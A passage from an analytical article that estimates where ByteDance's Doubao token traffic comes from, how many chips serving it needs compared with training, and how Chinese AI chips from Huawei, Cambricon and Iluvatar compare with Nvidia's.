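That result depends on the definitions matching, and they may not. The market share comes from the research firm IDC and covers model services on public clouds in China, so it probably leaves out BytePlus, which serves ByteDance's customers abroad. It's unclear from the reports whether the share includes video. It can't include most of ByteDance's own use, or Volcano Engine's figure would have been several times as high. CnTechPost described the 100 trillion tokens a day in March 2026 as calls on Volcano Engine's cloud, but much of that traffic could still be ByteDance's own if its apps reach the models through the same cloud.

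Revenue provides a separate check for 2026. Cheng's interviewer had heard that Volcano Engine aimed to earn 15 billion yuan from model services this year, but Tan would not discuss the figure. If half of that comes from language models, they would bring in about 20 million yuan a day. At the 1.96 yuan per million tokens that Volcano Engine quotes for agent work, that would buy about 10 trillion tokens a day, or 6% of the June total. At half that price, it would buy 21 trillion, or nearly 12%.

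The two methods use different data, and both suggest that outside customers account for roughly a tenth of the traffic. For them to account for half, the average price would have to be about 0.23 yuan per million tokens, less than a fifth of what Volcano Engine charges for reused tokens on Doubao 2.1 Pro. Heavy discounts or very cheap small models could bring the average down that far, but that seems unlikely.

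### Video, agents or the app?

If outside customers use 6% to 12% of the tokens and the app uses 5% to 20%, something else must account for roughly 70% to 90%. These estimates are crude, but they suggest that neither outside customers nor the app explains most of the growth, and video is too expensive to account for the rest.

The most likely explanation is automated work inside ByteDance. Securities Times reported that ByteDance already uses AI widely to write its own software, and its researchers use Doubao models to test other models and write training data. Coding alone probably doesn't account for all the growth. If 50,000 programmers each ran 50 tasks a day like the one described earlier, they would use 5.6 trillion tokens a day. The rest could come from much longer agent tasks, or from models that read large amounts of text and video for Douyin and other products.

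Agents are therefore the best of the three popular explanations, if the term includes ByteDance's own automated work as well as its customers' coding. The consumer app is the second-best. Its share may have shrunk during 2026, because ByteDance began shifting computing from consumer to business products in about April, according to 高 and 陈.

ByteDance does not publish two figures that would help greatly in explaining the growth: the share of tokens it uses itself, and the share its models reuse instead of processing afresh. A chip shortage probably held usage down, since 高 and 陈 believe Doubao would use more computing power if ByteDance could get more chips. ByteDance can postpone internal research jobs or run them overnight, but a person waiting for an answer in the app needs a free chip within seconds.

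## How much computing does this traffic need, compared with training?

Serving 180 trillion tokens a day probably takes a few hundred thousand chips comparable to the H800, a processor that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The number could be much lower if ByteDance's models reuse earlier results for most of the tokens instead of processing them again. By a common rule of thumb, pre-training one large model takes as much arithmetic as about three days of this traffic. With that much reuse, it could equal weeks or months of traffic.

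### One request in a data centre

Suppose the user from the earlier example sends Doubao the landlord's letter. ByteDance has not described every step that follows, but Alibaba has for its own service. *RTP-LLM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Alibaba's software, which runs about 100 models and processes hundreds of trillions of tokens a day, a load similar to Doubao's.

A front-end program splits the text into tokens, and a coordinating program chooses which machines will receive them. The coordinator looks for machines that are not too busy and already hold results for the same opening text. The front end then sends the tokens to those machines, where they wait briefly for the next pass through the model.

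In the first stage, prefill, the model processes all 612 tokens of the letter and question together. For each token, it computes intermediate results called keys and values, which it will need whenever it refers back to that token, and stores them in the key-value (KV) cache. Prefill also produces the first token of the answer. In the second stage, decode, the model generates the other 179 tokens one at a time. For each one, it reads the whole cache, then adds an entry for the new token. The front end converts the tokens to text and displays them as they arrive.

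The cache is large compared with the text. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, estimate its size from the published design of Meta's Llama 2 70B. That model has 80 layers, and each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token. Each key or value consists of 128 numbers of two bytes:

80 × (8 + 8) × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

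The letter, question and answer would therefore take up about 260 megabytes, although the text itself fills only a few kilobytes. Many newer models store less per token.

### Why prefill and decode strain a chip differently

In every pass, a chip fetches the model's parameters from memory and does arithmetic with them. For each token, it performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition.

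During prefill, the chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for all 612 tokens, so the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) estimates that this happens above about 256 tokens on Nvidia's H100, and even this short letter is well over that.

During decode, each pass handles only one new token per user. If each parameter takes up two bytes, the chip does one operation for each byte it fetches. By the same paper's figures, an H100 can do nearly 600 operations in the time it needs to fetch one byte, so a single user's answer would use less than 0.2% of its arithmetic capacity. A chip with faster arithmetic but the same memory would not produce the answer any sooner, so decode speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth.

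Companies get more out of each fetch by batching, or producing the next token for many users in the same pass. A 2025 paper from ByteDance and Peking University, *MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues), calculates that Nvidia's older A100 needs a batch of at least 156 requests before arithmetic limits its speed. But batching helps only with the parameters, which all users share. Each user has a separate KV cache, which the chip has to read in full for each of that user's new tokens.

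Many large models are now mixtures of experts, which makes batching harder still. Each layer contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. This saves arithmetic, but each expert processes only part of the batch. In Zhu and colleagues' example, Mixtral 8x22B sends each token to two of eight experts. A batch of 156 tokens then gives each expert 39 on average, and the experts use at most 25% of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE uses 8 of 256 experts, so by the same calculation each would receive about five tokens and the maximum would fall to 3%.

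Larger batches also slow down each user's answer. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 on 256 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips. With 96 requests per chip, users received a new token every 49 milliseconds and each chip produced 1,943 tokens a second. To bring the interval below 15 milliseconds, they had to cut the batch to eight, and output fell to 538 tokens a second per chip. The 180-token answer about the letter would take nine seconds at the slower setting and under three at the faster one, which would need 3.6 times as many chips for decode.

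Because the two stages need different things, large services often run them on separate groups of machines. Huawei has designed two versions of its Ascend 950 chip, one for each stage, according to the research group Epoch AI.

### What reuse saves

When the user asks a follow-up question, the cache from the first exchange may still be in memory. The model then has to process only the 12 new tokens of its 804-token input, which saves nearly all the prefill. The chip still has to store the cache entries for the other 792 tokens and read them during decode.

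How much of its input a service can reuse from a cache depends on what people do with the service. Arya and colleagues analysed more than 121 million calls to models behind Microsoft's office software in mid-2026. A research agent took about 80% of its input from the cache, compared with 27% for a chat product. The agent's calls also grew longer, from a median of about 10,000 tokens to 68,000 by the thirtieth call.

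Long sessions fill memory quickly. With Llama 2's design, 68,000 tokens take up 22 gigabytes, so an H100 with 80 gigabytes could hold at most three such sessions, even if the model took no space. Keeping every live session of the research agent in memory at its largest size would have taken an estimated 502 terabytes, the capacity of about 6,300 H100s, although the models were working for only 5.6% of the time the sessions were live.

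Companies therefore delete old caches or move them to cheaper storage. In Arya and colleagues' simulation, deleting a cache after an idle hour cut the memory needed by a factor of 3.6, while the share of calls that had to start over rose only from 4.1% to 4.5%. Sending an agent's next call to the right machine mattered more. Cache reuse averaged 89% when the call went to the same copy of a model, but 29% when it went to another copy in the same region. For this reason, Alibaba's coordinator checks where earlier results are stored.

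### From tokens to chips

180 trillion tokens a day is an average of about 2.1 billion a second. How many chips that takes depends on how fast each chip processes new input and produces output, and on the mix of the two in the traffic.

DeepSeek published detailed figures for its own service in early 2025. In 24 hours, its models read 608 billion tokens, 56.3% of them from the cache, and produced 168 billion, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek's language models could deliver massive profits even priced far below OpenAI*. The service used an average of 226.75 machines with eight H800s each, or 1,814 chips, so each chip handled about 4,950 tokens a second. At the same rate, Doubao's June traffic would need about 420,000 H800s.

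DeepSeek reported that a machine on prefill handled 73,700 tokens a second, including reused ones, while a machine on decode produced 14,800. At those rates, the day's traffic would have kept about 96 machines busy with prefill and 131 with decode, which together match the reported total almost exactly. Output therefore took 58% of the machines, though it made up 22% of the tokens.

Excluding reused tokens, each H800 processed about 4,000 tokens a second in prefill and generated 1,850 in decode. Zuo and colleagues measured 5,655 in prefill and 1,943 in decode for the Ascend 910. The table applies these speeds to five kinds of traffic, assuming that reused tokens need no computing. Two come from recorded traffic of a real chatbot and a real agent service, and *DualMap* (2026) lists their average lengths and cache shares. The last is the 50-step bug fix described earlier.

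| If all traffic resembled | Reused | Newly read | Produced | H800s needed | Ascend 910s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letter question | 0% | 77% | 23% | 660,000 | 530,000 |
| DeepSeek's service, early 2025 | 44% | 34% | 22% | 420,000 | 360,000 |
| The recorded chatbot | 39% | 58% | 3% | 330,000 | 240,000 |
| The recorded agent service | 58% | 40% | 2% | 230,000 | 170,000 |
| The 50-step bug fix | 96% | 3% | 0.7% | 23,000 | 19,000 |

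The table's Ascend figures come from a controlled test by Zuo and colleagues, while its H800 figures come from DeepSeek's live service, where demand is uneven. The table therefore doesn't show that the Ascend chip is faster. In its own controlled test, DeepSeek reached 7,839 tokens a second in prefill on the H800, nearly twice its live rate.

The recorded chatbot requests are also far longer than the letter question, at about 12,400 tokens each including the answer. If each of the roughly one billion daily uses of the Doubao app involved one such request, the app would account for about 7% of June's tokens, within the earlier estimate of 5% to 20%.

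Agents probably generate much of Doubao's traffic, so the bottom rows deserve more weight. Volcano Engine's average price for coding and agent work leads to a similar result, since the token mixes that fit this price would need between 30,000 and 80,000 H800s if all traffic were coding and agent work. But some of ByteDance's internal work may allow little reuse. For instance, a model that checks newly uploaded videos for Douyin reads something different each time.

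If half the tokens came from work like the bug fix and half from traffic like DeepSeek's, the average load would take about 220,000 H800s. ByteDance also needs enough chips for the busiest hours, and a peak 50% above the average would take about 330,000.

*Taming the Chaos* (2025), a ByteDance paper, allows a rough check. It describes a system that managed inference on "tens of thousands of GPUs" when Doubao's usage was just over 30 trillion tokens a day. If that means 20,000 to 90,000 chips, and they handled all of Doubao's traffic, six times the traffic would need 120,000 to 540,000 chips at the same efficiency. The number would be higher if the system covered only part of ByteDance's service, which is possible.

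Several other assumptions could change the estimate substantially. ByteDance does not disclose the size of its current models, and a model that uses half as many parameters per token needs roughly half the computing. Decode also slows down as the text grows. Both sets of measurements come from texts of 4,000 to 5,000 tokens, far shorter than many agent tasks, so the estimate in the bug-fix row is too low, perhaps by a wide margin.

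Hardware has also improved since 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis measured DeepSeek R1 at 6,310 tokens a second per chip on Nvidia's GB200 and 554 on the H100, with each user receiving 54 tokens a second. At the GB200's rate, June's traffic would take about 330,000 of these much more powerful chips, if the figure counts tokens read as well as produced. SemiAnalysis's results are compatible with DeepSeek's because the test conditions differed. DeepSeek's users received only 20 to 22 tokens a second, and more than half of their input came from the cache, while SemiAnalysis used prompts of fixed length.

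SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* describes a test the firm has since added, which replays real coding-agent sessions. Most of each request in that test comes from the cache, so it resembles agent traffic more closely.

Software can matter as much as the chip. After DeepSeek released its V4 model in 2026, engineers at AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, made it run more than 100 times as fast on AMD chips within 26 days, SemiAnalysis reported. The early software had worked badly, so this gain is little guide to what is possible on a well-tuned system. But an estimate of the chips needed could be very wrong if it is based on a new model's first weeks.

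### How ByteDance reduces the load

ByteDance's researchers have published several ways to get more tokens out of the same hardware. One of them, MegaScale-Infer, addresses the small batches that each expert receives in a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has an attention part, which reads the KV cache, and a part that contains the experts. During decode, attention needs memory bandwidth, while the experts need large batches. MegaScale-Infer runs the two parts on different chips. Many attention chips, each serving its own group of users, send tokens to the same set of experts, so each expert receives enough tokens to keep its chip busy.

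The split creates a new problem because every token has to travel back and forth between the two groups of chips at every layer. Zhu and colleagues divide each batch into smaller batches. While the attention chips work on one, the expert chips work on another, and then they swap. The researchers also wrote communication software that moved data 4.2 times as fast as Nvidia's standard library in their tests.

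In tests on models with 132 to 317 billion parameters, each GPU produced up to 1.9 times as many tokens in decode as with the best existing systems. If ByteDance achieved the same gain over DeepSeek's 2025 system, prefill would still take as long as before, so DeepSeek-like traffic would need about 305,000 H800s, down from 420,000. The real gain would probably be smaller, since DeepSeek had already tuned its system for this type of model.

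The two groups can use different kinds of chips. ByteDance can run attention on chips that offer more fast memory per dollar and the experts on chips that offer more arithmetic per dollar. Zhu and colleagues report at least 1.7 times as many tokens per dollar from such a mixture. A company that buys from several suppliers can therefore get more use out of a chip with one serious weakness than if it used that chip alone.

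*Taming the Chaos* addresses the changing balance between prefill and decode. If users suddenly send longer documents, the prefill machines fall behind while the decode machines stand partly idle. ByteDance's system adds or removes both kinds of machine together, taking into account their chips and the quality of the network between them. The system raised average GPU utilisation by 26.6 percentage points and saved hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours a day, with every 240,000 GPU-hours saved in a day freeing 10,000 chips.

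Researchers have continued along both lines in 2026. *HAWK* (2026) runs prefill on GPUs and decode on NPUs, processors designed specifically for neural networks, because the NPUs decoded about as fast as the GPUs and more efficiently. *FastAFD* (2026) examines when it is worthwhile to separate attention from the experts on Nvidia's tightly connected racks. In July, vLLM, a widely used free program for running models, gained a plug-in for this split.

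ByteDance can also reduce the number of tokens its models produce, as it did with the adjustable version of Doubao 1.6. If the model first writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning about the letter, the low setting, which cuts output by 77.5%, would reduce the request's H800 time by more than two thirds, because decode takes up most of that time. According to datayuan, customers had switched reasoning on in only 18% of cases before the change because of the delay and cost. If more of them use reasoning now that it is cheaper, the total load could still rise.

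### Compared with a training run

Pre-training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, compared with two for inference. Active parameters are those that the model uses for a given token. The extra four operations calculate how to change each parameter so that the model predicts the training data better.

Yicai reported that ByteDance's Seed team estimates leading foreign laboratories may pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens. Such a run takes 1,200 trillion operations per active parameter. Doubao's June traffic would take 360 trillion operations per active parameter each day if its models processed every token from scratch. For a model of the same size, 3.3 days of that traffic would equal one pre-training run, and a year of it would equal about 110 runs.

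When the models reuse earlier processing, the traffic takes longer to match the computing used in training. With DeepSeek's mix of traffic, the models would process only 56% of the tokens from scratch, and matching the training run would take six days. With the mix from the bug fix, it would take 89 days.

Operations are also an imperfect measure of how many chips a company needs, because chips do less useful arithmetic per second in decode. DeepSeek-R1 has about 37 billion active parameters. By the two-operations rule, DeepSeek's H800s did about 300 trillion operations a second in prefill and 140 trillion in decode, or 15% and 7% of their peak. If they could do 400 trillion in training, pre-training a model of R1's size on 200 trillion tokens would take about 1.3 million chip-days, equivalent to 13,000 chips running for 100 days. Traffic like DeepSeek's would use that many chip-days in about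 three days, and traffic like the bug fix would take nearly two months.

The computing needed also depends on the type of model. ByteDance offers models smaller than its flagship, and if the average token came from a model a quarter of the size, the traffic would take four times as long to use as much computing as the flagship's training run. Video probably raises the computing needed per token. Video models usually refine a whole clip over many passes, so they could take up more of ByteDance's chips than their small share of tokens suggests.

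Developing a model also takes more computing than a single pre-training run, because researchers test many ideas on smaller models and some large runs fail. If development took ten times as much computing as the single run, it would need 13 million chip-days. Serving a year of traffic at June's level would take about 154 million chip-days with DeepSeek's mix, or 12 times as many as development, but fewer than 9 million with the mix from the bug fix, or about two thirds as many. Inference is probably the larger load, since much of Doubao's traffic is unlikely to be as easy to reuse as the bug fix's, but we can't confirm this from the token total alone.

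### Inference as part of training

Training also includes some inference. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model attempts many tasks, such as fixing bugs or solving equations. A program or another model grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Producing these attempts is ordinary inference, with prefill, a KV cache and long stretches of decode. ByteDance may need this kind of computing almost continuously. Volcano Engine now sells a version called Doubao-Seed-Evolving that it updates two to four times a month, according to Tiger Brokers' *Doubao AI Model 2.1 Launches with Over 10x Token Usage Growth*.

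Synthetic data, which models write to train other models, requires even more inference. Seed estimates that it makes up at least half of the data leading laboratories use for pre-training. To obtain 100 trillion usable tokens, a laboratory may have to generate about 1,000 trillion. At its June rate, Doubao handles that many tokens in less than six days.

Generating these tokens takes much more computing than training on them. At two operations per active parameter, it takes 2,000 trillion operations, compared with 1,200 trillion for the pre-training run that uses the result. At DeepSeek's decode speed, it would take about 6.3 million H800 chip-days, nearly five times as many as the training run. A laboratory could reduce this by using a smaller model to write the data, or by using larger batches than a chatbot allows, since nobody is waiting for the next word.

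Synthetic data on this scale would account for little of Doubao's token total, even if ByteDance counts it. A year's 1,000 trillion tokens average 2.7 trillion a day, or 1.5% of the June figure. They could use a much larger share of the chips, because all of them are output tokens.

Chips can also switch between inference and training. DeepSeek used all its machines to answer requests during the busiest hours, then moved some to research and training at night. ByteDance could do the same with any chip that handles both jobs well enough.

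## Which chips can serve Doubao, and which can train it?

Chinese chips can serve Doubao models, and ByteDance has used some to pre-train a mid-sized model called Seed-OSS. There is no public evidence that it has trained a flagship Doubao model on them. Serving and pre-training use largely the same arithmetic, but a few chips can process a request, while pre-training needs thousands of chips running in sync for weeks.

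### Why serving takes a few chips and training takes thousands

Seed-OSS is a useful example because ByteDance has published its size. At two bytes each, its 36 billion parameters take up 72 gigabytes (GB), so they fit in the 128 GB memory of a single Huawei Ascend chip with room left for users' KV caches. vLLM's *Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct*, a guide to running the model, recommends eight GPUs but notes that the model also runs on consumer graphics cards such as Nvidia's RTX 3090. The extra chips mainly speed up answers and make room for more users.

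Training the same model takes more memory. The usual method needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter, its latest correction and a running record of earlier corrections. That comes to 576 GB, or five 128 GB chips, before counting the intermediate results for the text the model is reading.

Five chips would take far too long to train the model, however. ByteDance trained Seed-OSS on 12 trillion tokens, according to ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models Release* (2025). At six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 2.6 trillion trillion operations. One chip doing 200 trillion useful operations a second would need about 410 years, and 5,000 would need a month.

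Those 5,000 chips have to exchange data throughout training. The training software typically gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own share of the text. After every step, the groups combine their corrections so the copies stay identical. For Seed-OSS, one set of corrections is 72 GB at two bytes per correction. If a step covers 10 million tokens, the run takes 1.2 million steps, and a delay of 0.1 seconds per step adds 33 hours. Training therefore depends heavily on interconnect, the links that let many chips work on one job. In serving, separate copies of a model can answer different users without exchanging data.

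A broken chip also does more damage in training. A service can send the affected requests to another machine, but a training run usually has to stop and restart from its last saved copy. TMTPost's *字节跳动再出手！国产GPU的好日子，还在后头？*, a column that is enthusiastic about Chinese chips, cites an average daily fault rate of 0.3% for equipment in the first stage of a Huawei-based computing centre in Shenzhen. A run on 5,000 chips would average 15 faults a day if that rate applied to each chip, or about two a day if it applied to servers with eight chips each. Either way, the software has to save its progress often and recover quickly.

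Training also usually needs more precise numbers than inference. A chip can store a number in, for example, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Shorter numbers take up less memory, and the chip can process more of them per second. Huawei's Ascend 950 does twice as many operations per second in the 4-bit format FP4 as in the 8-bit format FP8. A finished model can often still work well when its numbers are rounded, and at 4 bits Seed-OSS would shrink to 18 GB. Training adds up many tiny corrections, which coarse rounding can wipe out, so developers normally keep part of the calculation in 16 or 32 bits. The FP4 speeds chipmakers advertise therefore matter mainly for inference.

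### When serving also needs many chips

A very large model has to be spread across many chips even for inference. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) cites reports that ByteDance was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, though the plan was at an early stage. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would need 40 chips with 128 GB of memory each. Those chips would have to exchange data for every token, so their interconnect would matter for serving as well as training.

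Long inputs also take up a lot of memory. Seed-OSS accepts about 524,000 tokens at once. If it stored as much per token as Llama 2 70B, one input of that length would need a 172 GB cache, which is more memory than any Huawei chip now on sale has.

Developers can also change a model to suit the chips. The Chinese company MiniMax designed its M4 model, released in late 2026, to store a quarter as much cache per token as the previous version, and moved most of the cache to cheaper solid-state drives. MiniMax says these changes raised prefill output 4.5-fold and decode output eight-fold, according to 第一财经, the Chinese edition of Yicai. M4 already runs on Huawei's Ascend 950DT and on a chip from Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head.

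### The candidates compared

The table lists the chips that ByteDance uses, has considered or might buy, with two other Nvidia chips for comparison. Speeds are theoretical peaks, in trillions of operations per second, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Chip | Intended job | Arithmetic speed | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | Sale in China under export limits | – | – | – | – | – |
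| Nvidia H200 | Training and inference | – | – | – | – | – |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Training and inference | Slightly below the 950PR | 128 | 3.2 | – | Epoch AI, 2026; BNN Bloomberg, March 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Inference, mainly prefill | 2,000 (FP4), 1,000 (FP8) | 128 | 1.6 | About 50,000 yuan | Epoch AI, 2026; BNN Bloomberg, March 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Work limited by bandwidth, such as decode | 2,000 (FP4), 1,000 (FP8) | 144 or 96 | 4.0 | About 70,000 yuan, or $20,000 (assumed) | BNN Bloomberg, March 2026; Epoch AI, 2026 |
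| Cambricon's current chip | Training and inference | – | – | – | – | TMTPost, June 2026 |
| Iluvatar Zhikai | Inference | – | – | – | – | Iluvatar CoreX, August 2026 |
| Iluvatar Tiangai | Training | – | – | – | – | Iluvatar CoreX, August 2026 |
| Kunlunxin P800 and M100 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| *Nvidia H100, for comparison* | Training and inference | About 2,000 (FP8) | 80 | Similar to the 950DT | – | Epoch AI, 2026 |
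| *Nvidia B300, for comparison* | Training and inference | 13,500 (FP4) | – | 8.0 | About $40,000 | Epoch AI, 2026 |

The yuan prices come from a March 2026 Reuters story, which BNN Bloomberg published as *Huawei’s new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba*. The story's sources expected a standard 950PR with ordinary memory and a premium version with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory placed right beside the processor. Huawei probably sells the premium version as the 950DT. The descriptions of Iluvatar CoreX's chips come from the company's own *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

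Only Huawei's two 950 chips have enough figures for a close comparison. They have the same processor but different memory, which affects how quickly each could answer the question about the landlord's letter. Suppose each chip runs Seed-OSS at one byte per parameter for a single user. At peak speed, either would process the 612 tokens of the letter and question in about 0.04 seconds. For each token of the answer, though, the chip has to fetch all 36 GB of parameters from memory. That takes at least 22.5 milliseconds on the 950PR and 9 milliseconds on the 950DT, so the 180-token answer would take about four seconds on the first and 1.6 seconds on the second. Real speeds would be lower on both.

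Batching narrows the gap between the two chips' arithmetic use but doesn't close it. At FP8, the 950PR can do 625 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, and the 950DT can do 250. Each user in the batch adds two operations per byte, so the 950PR would need about 310 users to keep its processor busy during decode, and the 950DT would need 125.

At the prices Reuters reported, the 950DT costs 40% more than the 950PR and has 2.5 times the bandwidth. Per yuan, the 950DT therefore provides nearly 1.8 times as much bandwidth, while the 950PR provides 1.4 times as much arithmetic. A company with plenty of both kinds of work would save money by using the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode.

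That saving depends on an uncertain price. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT costs $20,000, or about 135,000 yuan, and at that price it offers no more bandwidth per yuan than the 950PR. Neither this figure nor the one from Reuters' sources is a published list price. The sources gave theirs months before the 950DT was due to ship, and the scarcity of HBM in China could have pushed the price above what they expected.

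The comparison with Nvidia also depends on the job. A B300 has nearly seven times the FP4 speed of a 950DT but only twice the bandwidth. If the 950DT costs about $10,000, it offers twice as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300, and at $20,000 it offers the same amount. The B300 offers 1.7 times as much arithmetic per dollar at the lower 950DT price and 3.4 times as much at the higher one. Huawei's chips are thus most competitive in decode and least competitive in work limited by arithmetic, which includes most of pre-training. Nvidia's H20 has a similar balance because Nvidia reduced its arithmetic speed to meet American export limits but kept its memory fast.

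Li Yuxuan, who heads AI infrastructure technology at the Chinese developer ModelBest, told Lv and Chen that inference demands less of a chip's interconnect, memory bandwidth and software than training does. That is generally true of interconnect and software, but not of memory bandwidth, which limits the speed of decode.

### Connecting the chips

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's current racks link 72 chips, each of which can send 0.9 terabytes a second to the others in its rack but only 0.1 terabytes a second to chips in other racks. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, on which Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1, links 384 chips at 0.4 terabytes a second each. Huawei planned to ship a system at the end of 2026 that links 8,192 chips at 1.0 terabyte a second each.

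The last figure isn't directly comparable with Nvidia's. All 72 chips in Nvidia's rack can send data at full speed at the same time. In Huawei's largest system, a chip can send 1.0 terabyte a second into the network, but data for a distant chip then passes through several shared links that may be congested. Software has to keep the heaviest exchanges between neighbouring chips, and Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how well this works.

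These large systems particularly suit mixture-of-experts models. Spreading the experts over hundreds of chips leaves each chip with fewer parameters to store and fetch. The chips exchange tiny messages, so latency matters more than bandwidth. Large-scale serving can therefore benefit from Huawei's design even if a long training run does not.

Iluvatar says its communication software makes exchanges between machines about 30% more efficient and can run clusters of 10,000 chips stably. Completing a pre-training run on such a cluster is harder than keeping it stable, and Iluvatar doesn't name a customer that has trained a large model on one.

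### Moving code from CUDA

Developers usually write a model in a general programming framework. The framework calls kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers or calculating attention. Programmers wrote most kernels for CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. CUDA code doesn't run directly on Huawei chips, which have their own software, CANN.

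To move a model to another type of chip, engineers first convert or rewrite each kernel it uses. They then replace the library that passes data between chips, check that the results match, and tune the new version until it runs fast enough. A correct kernel can still be very slow if it uses the chip's memory badly. DeepSeek's release of 30 September 2026 gives an idea of the work involved. According to Huxiu's *华为芯片接连突破，国产模型四处找货* (2026), the company published a full set of tools for Ascend, from a compiler to libraries for calculation and communication, to match the set it already had for Nvidia chips.

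Inference needs less of this work because a service runs a limited number of finished models, and engineers can tune the kernels for each one. Training also needs kernels that work backwards through the model to calculate the corrections, and researchers keep changing the model's design, which can require new kernels. Small errors are also more dangerous in training because each step builds on the last, so a fault that would slightly worsen one chatbot answer could ruin weeks of training.

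Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. That attempt used an older generation of chips and software, so it doesn't show that the same attempt would fail now.

The software has improved since then. In November 2026 DeepSeek updated its attention kernels for the Ascend 950, and the best prefill result was 425 trillion operations a second, about 98.5% of the chip's peak, according to 第一财经. That implies a peak of about 431 trillion, which is less than half the FP8 speed in the table. The kernel probably uses a longer number format than FP8.

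A result of 98.5% for one kernel is weak evidence of how a whole service will perform, because the service also has to fetch parameters, move data between chips and wait for users. DeepSeek's H800 service reached only about 15% of peak in prefill. 第一财经 also cites the brokerage Citic Securities, which reports utilisation of over 98% for key parts of both prefill and decode when the 950DT runs a recent DeepSeek model. Citic cautions in the same report that performance still lags behind advanced foreign hardware.

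Huawei had struggled to persuade private technology companies to adopt the 910C in large quantities, according to the Reuters story in BNN Bloomberg. But ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order the 950PR after testing it. Reuters's sources attributed this to the newer chip's better compatibility with CUDA and faster responses.

The specifications make the first reason more convincing. The 950PR has only slightly more raw computing power than the 910C and half its memory bandwidth, so buyers were not simply choosing the stronger chip. They may have preferred a chip their engineers could use within weeks to one with better specifications that needed months of work. Support for shorter number formats and the attraction of a newer product may also have influenced them. Reuters did not report what the 910C cost.

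Huawei's competitors also advertise easy migration. Cambricon's own programming language, BANG, and its own links between chips both make it cheaper to move from CUDA, according to TMTPost. Iluvatar CoreX says developers have adapted more than 650 common AI models to its chips. Its newest training chip, released in July 2026, organises parallel work in broadly the same way as Nvidia's GPUs, which should make code easier to convert. Neither company has published a test of how long it takes to move a large model such as Doubao.

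ByteDance has to write and maintain another set of kernels for each new chip supplier. This work is easier to justify for inference, because the same few models run on very large numbers of chips. At 180 trillion tokens a day, even paying a hundred engineers for a year would add little to the cost of an answer.

### Who does what at ByteDance?

In June 2026 Lv and Chen reported that ByteDance had separated its chip supplies for training and inference. They said Huawei's Ascend chips were the basis for pre-training, Cambricon's served some mid-range and high-end inference, and Iluvatar's Zhikai chips suited the huge volume of everyday online requests. Their account draws on industry sources, and ByteDance hasn't confirmed it.

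The description of Huawei is the least convincing part. Huawei designed the 950PR for inference and planned to ship about 750,000 of them in 2026, half of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects it to make that year. ByteDance planned to order the 950PR while Chinese demand for inference was rising quickly. If those orders went ahead, a large share of ByteDance's Huawei chips must be suited mainly to answering users.

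The release schedule also makes it hard to see how Huawei chips could have been the foundation of ByteDance's flagship training by June, when Lv and Chen wrote. Full shipments of the 950PR were due only in the second half of the year, and the 950DT was due in the fourth quarter. In June, the Huawei chip best suited to large training clusters was still the 910C, which big private companies had been reluctant to buy in quantity. ByteDance could have been an exception, or it could have rented Ascend clusters instead of buying them.

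The 950PR could still do some training. Pre-training processes many tokens at once, as prefill does, so slow memory limits pre-training less than decode. But Huawei's public roadmap and reports from its customers describe the 950PR as an inference chip.

Accounts of Cambricon's role conflict. According to TMTPost, which retells the Yicai report, ByteDance uses high-end cards from both Huawei and Cambricon for large-scale training. Lv and Chen's version deserves more weight because it is closer to the original reporting. The two accounts could both be true, however, since Cambricon designs its chips for training and inference, and ByteDance may use them for both.

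The evidence is strongest for Iluvatar's role, because its accounts show which kind of chip is bringing in more revenue. Inference chips brought in 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share from training chips fell from 59% to 28%. Iluvatar attributes the growth in inference sales partly to an improved Zhikai chip that sold in larger numbers and at a higher price. Its gross margin was 36% on inference chips and 65% on training chips, which suggests that customers bargain harder over inference chips. These figures cover all of Iluvatar's customers, so they don't show how ByteDance would use its chips.

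This division of labour among Chinese suppliers leaves out Nvidia. According to Huxiu, ByteDance planned to use tens of thousands of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia for research outside China and for customers abroad. The division may therefore apply only to ByteDance's data centres in China, while some of its most demanding research takes place elsewhere on American chips.

Lv and Chen's scheme is a better guide to what each supplier sells than to how ByteDance uses chips in its data centres. Chips bought for inference may also be used for parts of training, such as reinforcement learning.

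### Pre-training Seed-OSS on Chinese chips

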